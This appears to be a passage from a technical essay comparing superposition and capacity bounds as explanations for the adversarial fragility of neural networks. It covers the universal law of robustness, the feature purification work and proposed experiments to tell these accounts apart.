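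In at least one kind of network, data points become features in superposition. The effect is clearest when the examples are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. An average example in this experiment had ten active features out of 10,000, so only about 1% of pairs of examples shared an active feature, but photographs overlap much more.

Henighan and colleagues did not test these networks with adversarial attacks, but the geometry suggests that the networks would be far steeper than √(M/m). Suppose 100 perpendicular examples are projected onto two dimensions, where they form a regular polygon, so that √(M/m) is about 7.1. If two neighbours have opposite labels, ±1, they are so close together that any classifier that reads only those two dimensions needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least 225.

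Shmalo proved that for two-layer networks with a single neuron, L must grow almost in proportion to n, rather than √n, when there are many more random points than dimensions. In very narrow layers, √(M/m) and √(n/k) can both be far below the L a network needs, so their agreement is weak evidence about what makes such a network steep.

### An argument that proves both

Some capacity bounds follow from the same argument as √(M/m). Suppose a network compresses M inputs into m dimensions with a linear map. Its output has to change by 1 when any one input changes from 0 to 1.

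A projection onto m dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction m/M of the squared length of such a change. For at least one input, a change of length 1 therefore shrinks to √(m/M) or less. The output must still change by 1 over this shorter distance, so L is at least √(M/m). This holds for any function the network applies after the compression, including ReLUs and thresholds.

Setting M = d and m = k gives √(d/k), the bound Bubeck and colleagues proved for two-layer networks when n is about as large as d. Their proof uses the same fact about projections.

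The argument also gives the minimum first-layer width that Kim and colleagues found for robust memorization. For 784 inputs and perturbation balls with half the largest radius that the gap between classes allows, their bound is 196 neurons. The superposition calculation also gives 196 dimensions (784/2²) if no readout may amplify a perturbation more than twofold.

This also removes an apparent difference between the two theories. The toy autoencoder has a separate output for each feature, whereas the universal law concerns a single output. But the argument works with a single output if that output has to respond to every feature.

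### More data points than dimensions

An input with d coordinates has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the argument can use at most d features. For 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions and a network with 600 neurons, the argument gives a bound of √(784/600), or about 1.1. The two-layer law gives about 10 if we ignore constants and logarithms.

Counting all 60,000 data points as features would produce the larger number, but the calculation would no longer be valid. The calculation assumes that an attacker has a budget for changing each feature separately. With more points than dimensions, the points overlap in the input itself, so moving towards one also changes the input's position relative to others.

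One of Shmalo's constructions uses thresholds to prevent interference between points. With two million neurons, the network can fit any labels on a million random points in 10,000 dimensions while keeping L below 5, even though there are 100 points per dimension and √(M/m) is therefore 10. Each point has a pair of neurons that stay off until the input's inner product with that point exceeds 3/4. The inner product between two different points is at most 1/8, so one point never activates another point's neurons.

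The lookup table that Bubeck and Sellke used to match their law shows even more clearly that crowding can increase without making the function steeper. As long as the points stay at least 1 apart, doubling their number doubles the points per dimension but leaves the Lipschitz constant L at 2, because the table has separate parameters for each point.

Keeping only 196 of the 784 coordinates roughly doubles L, even though each remaining coordinate has its own dimension and doesn't interfere with the others. Superposition is one way to compress an input, but compression can raise L by the same amount without it.

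### What the universal law leaves out

The lookup table has no hidden layer in which features could share directions, but the universal law still applies to it. The proof depends on how many functions p parameters can describe, not on features, so superposition cannot be the general reason for the law. Superposition could still be how particular neural networks become steep.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the number of dimensions. A network could have ten neurons in its first layer and 47 million parameters in later ones. For 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, the universal law would allow such a network an L of about 1. But its first layer compresses 784 coordinates into ten dimensions, so fitting random labels requires an L of order √(784/10), or about 9. A network can therefore have as many parameters as the law requires and still be fragile because it compresses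 its inputs.

Removing superposition does not necessarily take more parameters, either, as the constructions of Adler and Shavit show.

Even neurons and dimensions are not interchangeable. Shmalo's bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the function has a kink. Suppose the weight vectors of 600 neurons all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace. The network can still have kinks along 600 distinct hyperplanes, so this restriction leaves Shmalo's bound unchanged, but it raises the compression bound from about 1.1 to 9.

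The two accounts also apply under different conditions. The law gives a bound only when the training targets contain noise, but the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and of Stevinson and colleagues were vulnerable even with noiseless targets.

Conversely, wrong labels raise the law's bound without changing which features the inputs contain. Superposition could still explain the increase if the network stores each memorized mistake as an extra feature. If one label in ten is wrong, 60,000 training points would add 6,000 features. Experiments by Henighan and colleagues make this plausible, but their networks reconstruct inputs and have no class labels to memorize.

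### Mixed features without crowding

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) develops a theory that links mixed features to fragility and model complexity. The inputs are sparse combinations of d features, which have mutually perpendicular directions in d dimensions. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features. A two-layer ReLU network with somewhat more than d neurons learns the task by gradient descent.

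Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives nearly perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Many neurons learn one main feature plus a small amount of nearly all the others, which they call a "dense mixture". The mixture forms because each training step moves the weights towards the average association between inputs and labels, which involves every feature.

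On an ordinary input, few features are active, so the mixture has little effect. But an attacker can change all the features slightly in the direction of the mixture. This direction depends on the task, not the starting weights, so the same perturbation also works on other networks trained on the same task.

Adversarial training "purifies" the features by removing most of the mixture and leaving the main features in place. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network resists all perturbations of the size that fooled the original network. In a ResNet-34 experiment on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while the weights of most neurons stayed close to their original directions.

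The dense mixture has the same effect as interference because many small changes add up in one readout. But each feature has its own dimension, and the network has enough neurons to represent every feature separately. Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular features to rule out overlap as the cause. A wider layer would not prevent the mixture from forming, so finding mixed features in a fragile network does not show that it lacks capacity.

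The theory requires a more complex model for robustness, but "complex" here means able to ignore small signals. Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which about 25 are active, each with a strength of about 0.2. A linear classifier that gives every feature a weight of ±1 has a typical output of about 1 and a slope of 100, so a perturbation of length 0.01 spread over all the features can cancel the output.

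A classifier that ignores any feature weaker than 0.1 blocks this attack, because an attacker with a budget below 0.1 cannot make even one absent feature count. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's own tangent kernel cannot do this. The tangent kernel has one coefficient for each first-layer weight, so it does not fail for lack of parameters.

### Two views of superposition's role

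Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain six known phenomena, including why attacks look like noise, why they transfer between networks and why adversarial training is difficult. Superposition lets a small network imitate a much larger one whose features are rarely active. If robustness requires less interference between features, the network has to give up part of this advantage.

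If robust networks have to keep the same features, this argument gives a good reason for them to be wider. But a network can also reduce interference by representing fewer features. Elimadi found that adversarial training leads the toy model to do this, and suggested that the network drops fragile features because each one an attacker changes adds to the loss.

Neither study varied the width of the toy model, so their toy experiments do not show that extra dimensions would let a robust network keep more features. Bereska and colleagues varied the width of image classifiers and found that adversarial training tended to add features in wide networks and remove them in narrow ones. This fits the idea that robust networks use extra width, but the added features may not be the ones that narrow networks lose.

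Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They see it as complementing explanations based on the data or the network's design. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so interference may dominate in narrow layers and matter less elsewhere.

They also show that superposition can explain something that measures of capacity cannot. In one example, two classifiers each represent three classes in two dimensions. The directions of the first two classes are perpendicular in both classifiers. In one classifier, the third direction is halfway between those two. In the other, it is halfway between the first direction and the opposite of the second.

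The two classifiers have the same width and number of parameters, but the evidence for the third class is useful to an attacker trying to turn the first class into the second in only one of them. In that classifier, the same attack budget moves the difference between the two classes' scores about 1.4 times as far as in the other. The arrangement of the features therefore determines which attacks work best.

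Making a model larger may also do little to reduce superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger language models seem to represent more features, judging by the larger sparse autoencoders they require. If the number of features grows as fast as the width, the number of features per dimension does not fall. In that case, superposition would not explain any robustness that larger models gain.

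The evidence fits this narrower view better. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks are fragile even without crowding, and image classifiers stayed fragile even when Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension in the last layer.

### How closely each bound matches

The table sorts the main bounds by how closely they match superposition, and omits constants and logarithms. "Derivation" means the compression argument proves the bound. "Shared scaling" means the formulas match if data points count as features, but nobody has derived one from the other. "Direction only" means the bound and superposition both favour larger networks, but for different reasons or with different formulas.

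| Bound | Capacity | Relation to superposition |
|---|---|---|
| L ≥ √(d/k) for two-layer networks, n about d | Dimensions | Derivation |
| At least ρ²d first-layer neurons for robust memorization, n above d | Width, which limits dimensions | Derivation |
| L ≥ √(n/k) for two-layer networks, n well above d | Neurons | Shared scaling |
| L almost proportional to n with one neuron, n well above d | Neurons | Direction only |
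| Universal law, L ≥ √(nd/p) | Parameters | Direction only |
| About nd parameters when balls almost touch, fixed depth | Parameters | Direction only |
| Exponentially many parameters for new inputs | Parameters | Direction only |

The universal law also gives √(n/k) for two-layer networks, but only because they have about d parameters per neuron. The bound is no longer √(n/k) in networks with a different number of parameters per neuron.

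### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A useful experiment would vary the label noise while keeping the features, width and number of parameters fixed. Researchers could generate inputs from known features, label them by a known rule, flip some of the labels and train networks to fit every label exactly. For networks that do so, the sharper version of the universal law gives a bound proportional to σ, the square root of the noise level. Raising the share of wrong labels from 1% to 10% would triple this bound, from 0.2√(nd/p) to 0.6√(nd/p). Interference between the true features gives no reason to expect such an increase.

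The same experiment could test whether memorized mislabelled examples become features. Henighan and colleagues adapted the measure of a feature's dimensionality to single training examples. If mislabelled examples received larger shares of the hidden layer as the network became steeper, superposition might explain the steepness that the law predicts. Superposition would be a less likely explanation if the network became steeper without that change.

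Another experiment would change the width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A network with 600 neurons and 784 inputs has about 470,000 input weights. A network with 6,000 neurons has the same number if each neuron connects to a random tenth of the inputs. For 60,000 training points, √(nd/p) is about 10 in both networks, while √(n/k) falls from 10 to 3.2. If the wider network were much smoother, the number of neurons would matter even with the number of parameters fixed. If the two networks were equally smooth, the number of parameters would more likely be the limit, although training might have failed to find a smoother solution.

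Researchers could also test adversarial attacks on the networks of Henighan and colleagues, trained on increasing numbers of examples. If crowding causes the vulnerability, the networks should become more vulnerable as they store more data points in the same dimensions, then less vulnerable once they represent a few true features instead. The targets in this experiment contain no noise, so the universal law predicts neither the rise nor the fall.
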